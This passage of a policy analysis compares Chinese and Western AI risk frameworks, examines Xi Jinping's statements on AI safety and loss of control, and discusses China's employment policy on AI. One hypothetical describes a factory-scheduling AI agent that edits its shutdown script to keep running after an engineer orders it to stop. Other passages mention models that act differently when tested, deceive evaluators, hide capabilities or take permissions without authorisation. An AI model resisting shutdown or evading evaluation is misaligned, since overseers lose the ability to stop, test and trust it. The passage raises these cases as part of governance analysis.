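4. Monopoly unbalances the development of technology. Certain countries use blacklists, technology controls, industry standards and closed-source ecosystems to hold others back.
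5. AI strains the way the state governs society. Opaque algorithms may amplify prejudice, automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility, and the law often lags behind.
6. AI changes warfare at its root. Chen's example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he says AI helped to identify targets and support decisions.

Chen's passage on the second risk drew the most attention abroad. In it, he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as markers of a new phase in which AI finds vulnerabilities on an industrial scale and AI systems fight one another. His complaint was about what the models can do and who has them. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*), and he gave no example of an attack (Stan, 2026, *China's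 spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*).

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a similar warning in June 2026, saying that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months, according to Martin. Martin adds that reports of software vulnerabilities have since reached record levels, but that nobody has yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Chen did not discuss China's own offensive cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies. Days before his essay appeared, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, had used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Chen's general point about falling barriers to attack is plausible, but it applies to hackers in China as well as to China's enemies.

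His first remedy is the Party's overall leadership. *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, from the Hong Kong news outlet HK01, reports that he also wants a platform for supervising AI safety, better early warning, and regular guidance for companies and government departments. *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, from the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, gives a longer list. It includes research on AI chips, software frameworks and basic theory; national and local pools of data; and a network that links data centres in western China to users in the east. It also includes better laws, publicity campaigns and international cooperation.

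At least two of Chen's six risks are reasons to develop AI faster. If the danger is that foreigners can cut off China's technology, the remedy is to build more of it at home, so a good part of this concern is industrial policy. On the sixth risk, Chen argues that the side whose algorithms see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative in battle. A minister who believes this has a reason to want better military AI soon.

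The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* described the essay as one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI, and Chen as seeing those dangers mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. That description fits most of the risks on the list, but the fifth would be familiar to regulators almost anywhere. The English-language state press emphasized this more familiar side. The headline and subheading of China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) were about risk control and laws that cannot keep up with the technology, and did not mention hostile forces.

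### What the Chinese and Western lists share

Western lists of severe AI risks tend to be short. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* groups its risk tiers under four headings: cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), harmful manipulation and loss of control. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, based its sample policy, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), largely on the European Union's code of practice. The sample policy also covers cyberattacks, CBRN and loss of control.

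TC260 lists all three of these. In 2024 it warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It told developers to keep sensitive data from those fields out of training, and asked for better ways to trace who uses a system and for what. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 of the framework still includes every catastrophic risk in the American debate. Brian Tse, head of the safety research group Concordia AI, told reporters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently, according to Outlook India. That seems correct for the experts behind the framework, but it is less true of Chen.

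| Risk | TC260's framework | Chen's six risks | OpenAI's risk tiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-enabled cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, second | Yes |
| Biological and other mass-casualty weapons | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI escaping human control | Yes | No | Yes |
| Threats to official ideology | Yes | Yes, first | No |
| Supply cut-offs from foreign export controls | Yes | Yes, fourth | No |
| Disruption of employment | Yes | No | No |

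Cyberattack is the only risk in all three columns. Chen's essay does not mention runaway AI, so it is not evidence that Beijing fears losing control of AI. The omission does not show that his ministry thinks runaway AI is impossible, since its job is to watch for people and governments with bad intentions.

The comparison with OpenAI is slightly unfair to both, because OpenAI's framework is deliberately short and covers catastrophic risk, while TC260 wrote a general catalogue that includes biased algorithms and badly labelled data. A general Western catalogue would have many of those entries too, but it would be much less likely to include ideological security or foreign export controls.

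Ideological security means protecting the Party's official beliefs from challenge. In 2024 TC260 put it in the same entry as false information, discrimination and breaches of privacy, with a separate entry for "cognitive warfare", the use of AI to shape what a population believes. OhmyNews reports that both are in version 3.0. OpenAI's heading on harmful manipulation may cover some of the same bots and faked videos, but accurate criticism of the Party could threaten ideological security without manipulating anyone.

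TC260 counts supply cut-offs from export controls as an inherent risk of AI, in the same class as hallucination, even though they result from US policy rather than a technical flaw. TC260 seems to do this because the inherent class covers the hardware AI runs on, and so includes anything that endangers that hardware. The entry dates from 2024, when TC260 wrote that certain countries "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain". In the same document, it told developers who provide models and algorithms abroad to comply with export control requirements, presumably China's own.

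Classifying the loss of foreign chips as a safety risk makes domestic chipmaking a safety measure, so an official can support a chip factory and AI safety at the same time. It also means that American negotiators who come to discuss safety may find US export controls on China's list of risks. The official wording is about development barriers and monopoly, which are grievances about competition. A safety-based version of the concern would be reasonable, since a hospital or power company that depends on an AI system could be in trouble if its hardware supplier vanished.

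### A faked video and an agent that will not stop

A convincing AI-generated video in which a Chinese leader announces that a large bank has failed would be mainly an application risk for TC260, because a person misused a working tool. If the maker had to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, the video would also expose an inherent flaw in the model. If so many fakes circulated that people stopped believing real announcements, the damage might also count as a derivative risk. The video doesn't require a frontier model, so its risk grade would depend far more on the setting and scale than on the model's level of intelligence.

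Chen would not need these distinctions. He would put the video under his first risk and focus on who made it and why. TC260's 2024 remedies, clear labels on AI-made content and better detection tools, would help against a bank hoax but are less useful for deciding what to do about satire. A clearly labelled comic video of a leader deceives nobody, but officials who read the entry on ideological security broadly could still call it a risk.

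Suppose an AI agent schedules the machines in a factory. When an engineer tells it to stop, it edits the shutdown script and carries on. TC260's box classes this behaviour as an inherent risk, a fault in the model. But the agent could edit the script only because someone had given it permission, and excessive permissions are an application risk. The possibility that an outsider hijacked the agent's goal is also an application risk. If agents everywhere overrode shutdown orders and nobody could stop them, that would be the derivative risk of AI escaping human control.

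These distinctions matter because TC260 has separate countermeasures for each class and wants developers, service providers and users to have separate responsibilities. After an accident, the developer could blame the factory's permission settings, the factory could blame the model, and both could cite the framework. The accident wouldn't clearly fit anything on Chen's list unless a foreign agency had taken over the agent, in which case it would resemble what he complained about with the "Lobster" tools.

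The appendix on agents offers the most practical answer, which is to give an agent only the permissions it needs. An agent with permissions only for scheduling could not access the shutdown script, whatever its model's output. This protection is inexpensive and doesn't require deciding who is at fault for the behaviour. But it works only if the permissions hold, and TC260 warns that models may acquire system permissions without authorisation. Testing each model before the factory installs it would help, but the committee also says that some models behave differently when they detect a test.

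## What is known about the leaders' own concern

TC260's framework and Chen Yixin's essay show what a committee of experts and one ministry count as risks, but not what Xi Jinping and the other members of the Politburo believe. Leadership concern means a belief among those 24 people that AI could do serious harm, held strongly enough to affect their decisions.

The leaders' public statements about AI risk are easy to check, but they make them for a purpose. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018) quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who says that the Politburo's study sessions, at which experts lecture its members, also serve to send signals to lower officials, build consensus and improve the leaders' image. Other people's reports of what the leaders think may be closer to their private views, but the sources are often anonymous.

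The third kind of evidence is decisions that an unworried leadership would have avoided because they sacrifice growth, speed or prestige. Holding back a strong Chinese model because it failed a safety test would be a good example. Rules can also require such sacrifices, but they are evidence of worry only about the danger they address. *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, says regulators slowed approvals for self-driving technology after a crash involving a Xiaomi car killed three students in March 2025. This burdened carmakers, but it is evidence of worry about road deaths and very little evidence of worry about runaway AI.

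### The public record

The table below gives the main statements by Xi and the central Party bodies. The percentages are rough shares of the words in the English text.

| Date | Occasion and audience | Wording on risk | How much is about risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 October 2018 | Politburo study session on AI | "secure, reliable, and controllable" | Two sentences, about 6% |
| 30 May 2023 | National security meeting of Party leaders | "security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence" | Threats dominate, but AI gets part of one sentence |
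| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision, for the whole Party | "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | One clause in a long document |
| 25 April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | "unprecedented risks and challenges" | One paragraph, about 12% |
| 20 January 2026 | Speech to provincial and ministerial leaders | "spiral out of control" | A warning in a speech on the five-year plan |
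| 30 January 2026 | Politburo study session on future industries | 技术失控 ("technology out of control") | One sentence |
| 8 July 2026 | Speech to scientists and engineers | "increasingly apparent double-edged sword" | A warning in a mostly upbeat speech |
| 17 July 2026 | World AI Conference, before foreign leaders | "always under human control" | About a sixth |

The 2018 session was almost entirely about getting ahead in AI. In DigiChina's translation of the official account, Xi wanted scientists to "bravely charge" into unexplored parts of the field and described AI as a way for China to gain the initiative in global technological competition. The two sentences on risk come near the end, shortly after a call to use more AI in public security. Without naming a particular danger, Xi asked officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks" and called for research on legal, ethical and social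 issues.

The national security meeting in May 2023 came six months after the release of ChatGPT. According to the Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023), the official statement mentioned AI alongside internet data, straight after a call to safeguard political security. The line about preparing for "worst-case and extreme scenarios" referred to China's national security in general, not AI specifically. On the same day, hundreds of scientists and executives, mostly outside China, signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but the Associated Press quotes nothing comparable from the Chinese meeting.

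The Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee, adopted a decision mainly about economic reform. The Carnegie Endowment called the decision's clause on AI oversight potentially significant. The clause is short, but as part of a Party decision it has more political authority than the other statements in the table. The plenum's document listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters, according to The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024). This is a clue to what *anquan* meant there, since disease outbreaks and earthquakes have little to do with censorship.

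The Politburo held its second study session on AI in April 2025, after DeepSeek had shown that it could build impressive models. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports Xi's speech in six paragraphs. Four are about innovation, chips, data, industry, funding and talent, one is about risk, and one is about international cooperation. Xi called for faster work on laws and for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

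Specialists disagreed about how much this session had changed. In DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, Scott Singer called the line about "unprecedented" risks Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to then. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was more struck by how closely the session followed earlier Party messages, and noted that the official account did not mention large language models, agents or AGI. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI found the word "unprecedented" new and a whole paragraph on safety unusual, but concluded that Xi had amplified existing priorities without changing direction.

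The length of the passages on risk supports Toner and the Concordia authors more than Singer. In English translation, the passage is 75 words long in Xinhua's 2018 account and 74 in its 2025 account. Its share of the text roughly doubled because the second account was about half as long. Even the call for early warning and emergency response had precedents. Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a revised national emergency plan from February 2025.

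Singer also saw a sign of foreign influence in Xi's description of AI as an international "public good", which resembles language in a 2024 statement by an international group of AI safety scientists. The phrase seems to be weak evidence of concern about safety, because in the official account it opens a paragraph about helping developing countries build their technological capabilities.

### The statements of 2026

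Xi's warning that AI must not "spiral out of control" probably comes from a speech he gave on 20 January 2026, which is easy to confuse with another he gave that month. He was opening a seminar at the Central Party School, attended by provincial and ministerial leaders and the rest of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership. Xinhua's headline was about a good start to the new five-year plan. The Star reports that Xi gave the warning to officials from across the country, in a speech that called the new technology "epoch-making". Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) dates the "epoch-making" remark to the Party School session.

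In the same speech, Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He told officials to be cautious, and to anticipate and prevent problems. They would have to act on this advice, unlike the guests at a diplomatic event.

The other speech, to the Politburo on 30 January, was about "future industries", including quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines). In the official account, which CSIS published in translation as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asks officials only to "guard against related risks". Months later, the Party journal *Qiushi* published the speech itself, which Huanqiu reproduced. In that version, Xi names the risks as technology going out of control, ethical breakdowns and the misuse of data.

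Xinhua may have left the list out in January, or *Qiushi*'s editors may have added it before publication. Either way, the Party put the phrase into the authoritative text. But Xi was discussing all the future industries together, not AI in particular. The same sentence also calls for a good environment for innovation, and the rest of the speech is mainly about how to develop these industries.

On 8 July Xi addressed a national science conference and the members of China's two main scientific academies, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026). He said science should be "application-oriented", as People's Daily Online's *Scientists vow quicker path to applications* (2026) reported, and wanted universities to work closely with companies. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets his remark about a double-edged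 sword as a change in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". The words "increasingly apparent" are limited evidence for that change, though they are stronger than the "potential risks" of 2018.

Nine days later, Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The full official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), begins with four questions for humanity, of which only the last is mainly about access to the technology. He asked how people can get along with "thinking machines", how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can adapt to ethical challenges, and how everyone can have AI while the divide between countries keeps widening.

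His answers gave more space to progress and cooperation than to risk. His four recommendations covered, in order, openness and innovation, awareness of risk, cultural diversity, and global governance. He returned to risk at the end, calling for measures to "forestall loss of control". He also said that China wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop with speed and stability.

In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls the Shanghai speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He may have mentioned it earlier, in his January speech at the Party School. The New York Times gives that warning only in English, so it is unclear whether Xi used *shikong* ("loss of control") or a milder expression. If he used *shikong* in January, the Shanghai speech was only the first time he raised the danger before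 a foreign audience.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, writing in the same forum, paid more attention to where Xi put the passage on risk. She says leaders used to leave safety until the end or include it in a catch-all reference to governance, but Xi gave it a prominent place, which she calls a "subtle but meaningful" shift. The rising share of words on risk in the table fits her reading, but the figures are not fully comparable, because those for 2018 and 2025 come from a news agency's summaries and the one for Shanghai comes from a full speech to foreigners.

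Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 adds little firm evidence about his own concern. He and Donald Trump had agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). At a banquet during that visit, Trump invited Xi to the White House for 24 September, according to a transcript from Senate Democrats (2026). Officials on both sides therefore had months to prepare what the leaders would say. Xi's exact words on AI in Washington remain unconfirmed, and either government's description of the talks would be a poor substitute for them.

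### What others report

The best-known report on Xi's private views is an August 2024 article in which The Economist asked whether he was an AI "doomer", someone who thinks AI could threaten humanity's existence. The article argued, on evidence of very uneven quality, that Chinese scientists with such fears were gaining influence and that Xi was taking them seriously.

The Economist reports that Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, warned Xi in Beijing in July 2023 about catastrophic AI risks. Xi had therefore heard the argument from someone he was willing to receive, though this doesn't show how he responded. The Economist also reports that AI risks became a subject of study sessions for Party leaders in spring 2024, but it doesn't name the sessions or say which leaders attended.

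In June 2024 Xi sent a letter to the computer scientist Andrew Yao that praised his work on AI. A month later, Yao said that AI was a greater existential risk to humans than nuclear or biological weapons. The letter shows that Xi respects Yao, but Xi could admire Yao's research and teaching without sharing his fears.

The strongest evidence of the leaders' concern is a study guide for Party officials. According to The Economist, the guide says China should abandon "uninhibited growth" that sacrifices safety. It also says that AI will determine "the fate of all mankind" and must always be controllable, and that officials should regulate before harm occurs. If Xi wrote those lines, they would be better evidence of worry about AI than anything else on the public record by then. But The Economist reports only that he "is said to have personally edited" the guide, and gives no source. Editing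 could mean anything from rewriting a passage to approving a draft.

However, the same article reports that most Chinese security officials saw falling behind the United States as a bigger danger than unsafe AI, and that the science ministry and the economic planners also favoured faster development. A national AI law disappeared from the 2024 agenda because of these disagreements. The Economist said that the decision would depend on what Xi thought. If so, he either did not want the law enough to insist on it or did not get involved.

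More is known about who has spoken to the leaders than about who has persuaded them. Gao Wen lectured at the Politburo session in 2018, Zheng Nanning at the 2025 session, and Yu Xiaohui of CAICT at the January 2026 session on future industries. Toner described Zheng as an "old-school" machine learning researcher who specialised in computer vision and pattern recognition, which were not the areas then booming. None of the three lecturers is among the scientists The Economist named as worried about humanity's survival: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng.

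*Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) presents a lecture on AI's development and social impact to the standing committee of the national legislature. A lecture proves only that the leaders heard the speaker, and there are other channels for reaching them. The leaders also have more occasions to hear from technologists now. In *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026), Trivium China calculated that the current Politburo had spent roughly a quarter of its study sessions on technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023.

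The Jamestown Foundation, a US research organisation, describes a group of advisers who want much faster progress and present AI as a cure for China's economic problems. It also finds sceptics among the elite, whose worries include safety, wasted resources and the effect on labour. An adviser who thinks local governments are wasting money on AI may argue for restraint without fearing that the technology will escape control. It has not been confirmed which of these people Xi listens to most.

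### Three explanations of the same words

Xi may be worried that people will lose control of AI. He may be worried about keeping the Party in power and describe that worry in similar language. Or he may be telling foreign governments what they want to hear. These explanations are compatible, but they differ in what we would expect him to say and to whom.

The word "controllable" (可控) does not help in choosing between the three explanations. Arcesati notes that control in Chinese AI policy may refer to politics, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xinhua's short account of the April 2025 session uses the word in two senses. Xi first wanted "autonomously controllable" chips and software, which DigiChina's editor explains as free of problematic foreign dependence or interference. He then asked officials to ensure that AI itself was controllable. Xi did not say what might go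 wrong, so the 2018 formula and the "unprecedented" risks of 2025 fit all three explanations.

The May 2023 statement points only to worry about Party rule. Party leaders issued it after a meeting on national security, mentioned political security in the same sentence as AI, and described no technical failure. They may also have discussed losing control of AI in private, but nothing in the published text suggests it.

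Some other parts of the Shanghai speech can only be explained as diplomatic positioning. Xi used about the last quarter of his paragraph on risk to object to countries overstretching the idea of national security in AI. He also offered developing countries 5,000 places on training and seminar programmes. Before the conference, 29 countries had signed an agreement with China to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. PBS quotes George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, as saying that the organization could be China's answer to a US-led initiative on AI supply chains.

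It is harder to tell whether Xi's line about forestalling loss of control reflects concern or diplomacy. Lu argues that as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing gains more from showing foreign audiences that it shares their concerns. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. But diplomacy doesn't explain why Xi also warned provincial leaders in January and scientists earlier in July. Foreigners could read about both speeches in state media, but the main audience was domestic.

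*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's official summary of the Shanghai speech, keeps the demand that AI remain under human control but omits the line about preventing the loss of that control. If Beijing had meant that line mainly as a message to foreigners, the ministry would probably have kept it. But officials may just have been shortening the speech, since the summary also omits most of what surrounds the line.

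None of the leaders' statements can be explained only by real worry about losing control of AI, though two come close. The Third Plenum's clause was meant for a domestic audience and appeared alongside items on biohazards and natural disasters, so neither diplomacy nor censorship explains it well. But the drafters may have been thinking of ordinary accidents. In the *Qiushi* text, Xi listed technology going out of control separately from ethical breakdowns and misuse of data, which suggests he saw it as a distinct danger. However, he was also talking about fusion and brain-computer interfaces, and he did not say which technology he meant.

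In Shanghai, Xi also used TC260's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks. Since inherent risks come from the technology itself, this is a better clue to the leaders' concern than the word "controllable". Arcesati suggests that it could reflect concern about safety flaws in model design. She also cautions that neither the speech nor other policy signals make clear that the leaders worry about alignment as AI safety researchers understand it, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal described human control more broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power.

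Based on the evidence from 2026, Xi more likely than not regards loss of control as a real danger. He raised it, or something close to it, before several audiences, and at least some of his vocabulary matches that of China's technical experts. Loss of control is much less likely to be his main concern about AI, because in every speech he gave on the subject, he spent far more time on how to develop and use the technology.

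The timing has more than one possible explanation. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese AI policy shifts between control and growth in cycles, depending on how strong leaders think the country's technology and economy are. Leaders who think China is behind have less reason to dwell on the dangers of frontier models it doesn't yet have. When Chinese companies start building such models, leaders may become more worried because the danger is closer, or more willing to talk about it because caution now has fewer drawbacks. Lu gives a similar account of Xi's change in tone, so the change alone can't show whether leaders became more worried or more willing to talk.

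It would be much more informative if China's leaders gave up other goals for the sake of safety, but the Shanghai speech suggests they wouldn't. In it, Xi urged countries to encourage open source, despite the risk of users removing safeguards. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in the same forum, took this as a sign that Beijing isn't ready to give up open source despite its safety concerns. She thinks the popularity of Chinese models offers a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

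She also expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Arcesati cites media reports of possible restrictions on access to Chinese open-source models, but says it is unclear whether these come from worry about alignment or about technology leaking abroad. A ban on foreign downloads alone would suggest that Beijing wanted to protect Chinese technology. If the restrictions also stopped companies from releasing dangerous models to users in China, worry about the models themselves would be a much better explanation.

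## The official claim that development and security support each other

In his speeches on AI, Xi usually talks briefly about its risks and mostly about developing it. Chinese officials see no contradiction in this, because the Party formula of "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全) requires them to plan growth and protection from threats together, since each is supposed to serve the other.

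### Two first priorities

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, explained the formula in an April 2026 article in *Qiushi*, tracing it to statements Xi has made since the 2012 Party congress. Xi called development and security the two wings of one body, and said that development is "an absolute imperative" and so is security. The first half of that statement is Deng Xiaoping's slogan about growth, so Xi was giving security the standing that Deng had given the economy.

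Chen also puts both first, calling development the "primary task" (第一要务) and national security the "number one priority" (头等大事). He doesn't say which should give way when they conflict. He does write that coordinating them has become "more arduous" as risks have grown, which suggests that they don't always support each other.

TC260 applies the same pairing to AI. In the opening principle of its Framework 3.0, it calls for equal weight on development and security, and in the same sentence makes promoting AI innovation the "first task" (第一要务) and preventing AI risks the "starting point and end point" (出发点和落脚点) of governance. DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) lists "Prioritizing the innovative development of AI" among the principles of the first version, so the preference for innovation predates Framework 3.0.

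*China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (PTI, 2026) paraphrases the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying, a day after version 3.0 came out, that Beijing puts "equal emphasis" on AI development and security. TC260 also asks for equal weight on both. But innovation can't both come first and have the same weight as security if "first" and "equal" describe the same kind of priority.

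The most sensible reading of "equal emphasis" is that officials should put most of their effort into innovation and treat security as a floor they must not go below. This fits the "bottom line" of security that Guo and TC260 both mention. Neither explains the formula this way, however, and "equal emphasis" would be an odd way to describe it.

A minimum safety standard is also useful only if officials know what it requires. Chongqing's municipal government has numerical 2030 targets for its AI industry and for AI adoption. But its safety goal for that year is only a governance system that is "basically sound" (基本健全), a description that almost any set of rules could meet.

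### The argument in steps

Officials usually assert that development and security support each other in AI, without arguing for it step by step. The table below is an attempt to reconstruct such an argument from their statements.

| Step | What officials have stated | What is reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falling behind in AI is itself a threat | Chen calls high technology a "main battlefield" of international competition | That the threat includes falling behind on frontier models, as well as on chips or weapons |
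| The means of making AI safe come from technical strength | Development raises "national security strength" | That a stronger AI industry will produce better safeguards |
| Rules can manage AI's risks | Laws, ethics and other rules will keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", in Guo's words | That this will stay true of much more capable models |
| So China need not choose | Development and security are two wings of one body | The word "so" |

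The fear of falling behind was already present in the 2017 plan that set the 2030 goal. In that plan, the State Council observed that the main developed countries treated AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and national security, and it wanted China to build a first-mover advantage (先发优势). By April 2026, Chen was describing technological competition between great powers as "close-quarters combat".

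But every rival can reason the same way. PTI reports that Donald Trump dismissed calls for restraint in September, claiming that China would benefit from efforts to restrict AI and writing, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" If two governments each speed up for fear of the other, both could end up less safe than if both had gone slower. A lead also protects a country only from other people's AI, not from failures in its own.

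Guo answered that no single country or company can find effective solutions alone, so all countries should build a global framework together. Guo thus accepted that the problem is collective, but until such a framework exists, each government has the same reason to hurry. The fear of falling behind is a good argument for securing chip supplies but a much weaker one for being first.

The claim about technical strength also has some merit, since a country that can't build advanced models will struggle to test them or to recognise an attack that uses one. But a country's skill at building models can grow faster than its skill at securing them. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

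Technical strength is probably necessary for safe AI, but someone also has to apply it to safety, and an industry competing for customers may not do that unprompted. Officials partly concede this. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, told CCTV News in September 2026 that compliance testing still had gaps. He said China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components, and for how well a model's guardrails work.

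TC260 wants governance that "runs alongside" (随行伴跑) the technology and adjusts as it changes. The best objection is that a regulator can enforce a rule only if it can tell when a person or an AI system has broken it, and the committee's own list of risks includes models that deceive their evaluators and hide what they can do.

Li Yangchun, of a research institute on cyberspace, described to CCTV News a system that could partly answer this objection. Companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, regulators make spot checks, and the tests change as the models do. Several layers of checks are better than one, but a model that can recognise a test might pass them all by behaving differently while it is being tested.

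Another possible reply is that there is still time. The think tank that tested the coding models also ranked loss of control from AGI as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. That judgement has become harder to rely on since TC260 wrote that AI was already showing signs of recursive self-improvement. Some experts close to the regulators had begun to change their views before then. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, whose commentary the CAC published, described a "major leap" in the core objective, from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

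Even if officials are right that development and security generally support each other, they may still sometimes have to choose between them. Training and rest both make a runner faster over a season, but she can't do both on the same afternoon. A defender of the formula could reply that "coordinating" is an instruction to settle such conflicts, not a denial that they exist. Chen's remark about arduous work supports this reading. Read this way, the formula is more reasonable but less informative, because officials still need to know how to settle the conflicts.

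### Four kinds of tension

How hard a conflict is to settle depends on what kind it is. When two aims conflict, more of one means less of the other, and neither time nor money changes that. Competition for resources is easier to settle, because a larger budget or more trained people can end it. In a conflict over timing, both aims are achievable but one needs longer, so a delay may resolve it. When ministries conflict, each may be doing its own job well, and the leadership can decide between them.

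The clearest recent dispute over money is about AI's effect on the rest of the economy and hardly involves safety spending. Lianhe Zaobao reported that on 3 November 2026 Xiao Yuanqi, a deputy head of China's financial regulator, said an excessive concentration of investment in AI was pushing up borrowing costs for other industries. Two economists the newspaper interviewed, Xu Tianchen and Chen Bo, did not think AI was crowding out traditional industries and said China's problem was weak demand for investment. If they are right, a general shortage of capital is probably not what holds back spending on AI safety.

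The supply of talent is harder to judge. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), cites a report in the Chinese outlet LatePost that engineers now find it harder to get interviews at AI laboratories, which have moved from building whole teams to filling specific gaps. This suggests that ordinary AI engineers are less scarce than they were, but people who know how to test a frontier model may still be rare.

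### Jobs

On 23 October 2026 the government published a set of opinions from the State Council's General Office on making the spread of AI "employment-friendly". The opening paragraph includes the formula about development and security, and 18 tasks follow. The first is to press on with AI Plus and create new work in the AI industry. The sixth is to reduce the number of people AI replaces.

To do this, the General Office wants AI to be used first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. In labour-intensive industries, officials should be "steady and cautious" (稳慎) about the scope, intensity and pace of its use. Companies introducing AI on a large scale are to consider an "unemployment buffer period" (失业缓冲期), in which they give affected workers notice and help them retrain or move to other posts. The General Office also added AI to the risks covered by the state's mechanism against mass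 unemployment, with contingency plans to follow.

The Chinese text of the 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses requires officials to assess job risks before approving AI projects in fields with market-access controls, if the projects could cause a large shock to employment. For other projects, officials should carry out assessments "in light of actual conditions" (结合实际), which gives them wide discretion. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, leave out the market-access condition and describe the requirement as applying to high-impact AI projects. Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, includes the condition but begins by saying that companies must do the assessing, although for those projects it is part of an official review.

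In *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026), an analysis on the business site Huxiu, the legal commentator Zhang Ying points out that the opinions create no binding duty. They don't define a large shock, provide a method for measuring one or set penalties. Zhang still considers the assessment the most substantial part of the document, because officials will carry it out inside an existing review and detailed rules could later turn it into a real checkpoint. That seems right, but for now little stops an official who wants to approve a project.

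Most of the argument over jobs is about timing. Chen Bo, an economist at the National University of Singapore, told Lianhe Zaobao that technological revolutions replace workers quickly, while the new industries they create take time to appear. Because nobody can yet say what those industries will be, he would concentrate on slowing the replacement. Optimistic official commentary usually describes the same pattern but emphasizes the new jobs. In January 2026, a commentary on Huanqiu argued that the steam engine, the assembly line and later machines had all destroyed some jobs and then created many more.

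Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, told Beijing Daily in *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (2026) that the risk would stay controllable if the technology and industry changed gradually. He thinks the Chinese state is strong enough to manage the pace of change. But he said the internet was valuable mainly for connecting things, whereas AI stands out for its ability to replace labour. If he is right, the comparison with earlier technologies is less comforting than the Huanqiu commentary suggests.

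Cai Fang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, warned in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025) that AI may create jobs later than it destroys them and may also create fewer. A buffer period and retraining could help workers through a delay, but they would not solve a permanent shortage of work. In that case, the wide use of AI and full employment would be conflicting aims. Elsewhere, Cai treats some disruption as inevitable and says dealing with it requires reform of welfare and household registration (Cai, in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*).

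The available figures don't show whether the new jobs are delayed or won't appear at all. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that the recruitment platform Maimai counted 789% more new AI-related job postings from January to July 2026 than in the same period of 2025, but it doesn't give the 2025 number. The retailer JD.com plans to train 700,000 manual workers for other jobs, but its robot maintenance jobs will probably employ only about 10,000 people, Zhang Ying writes.

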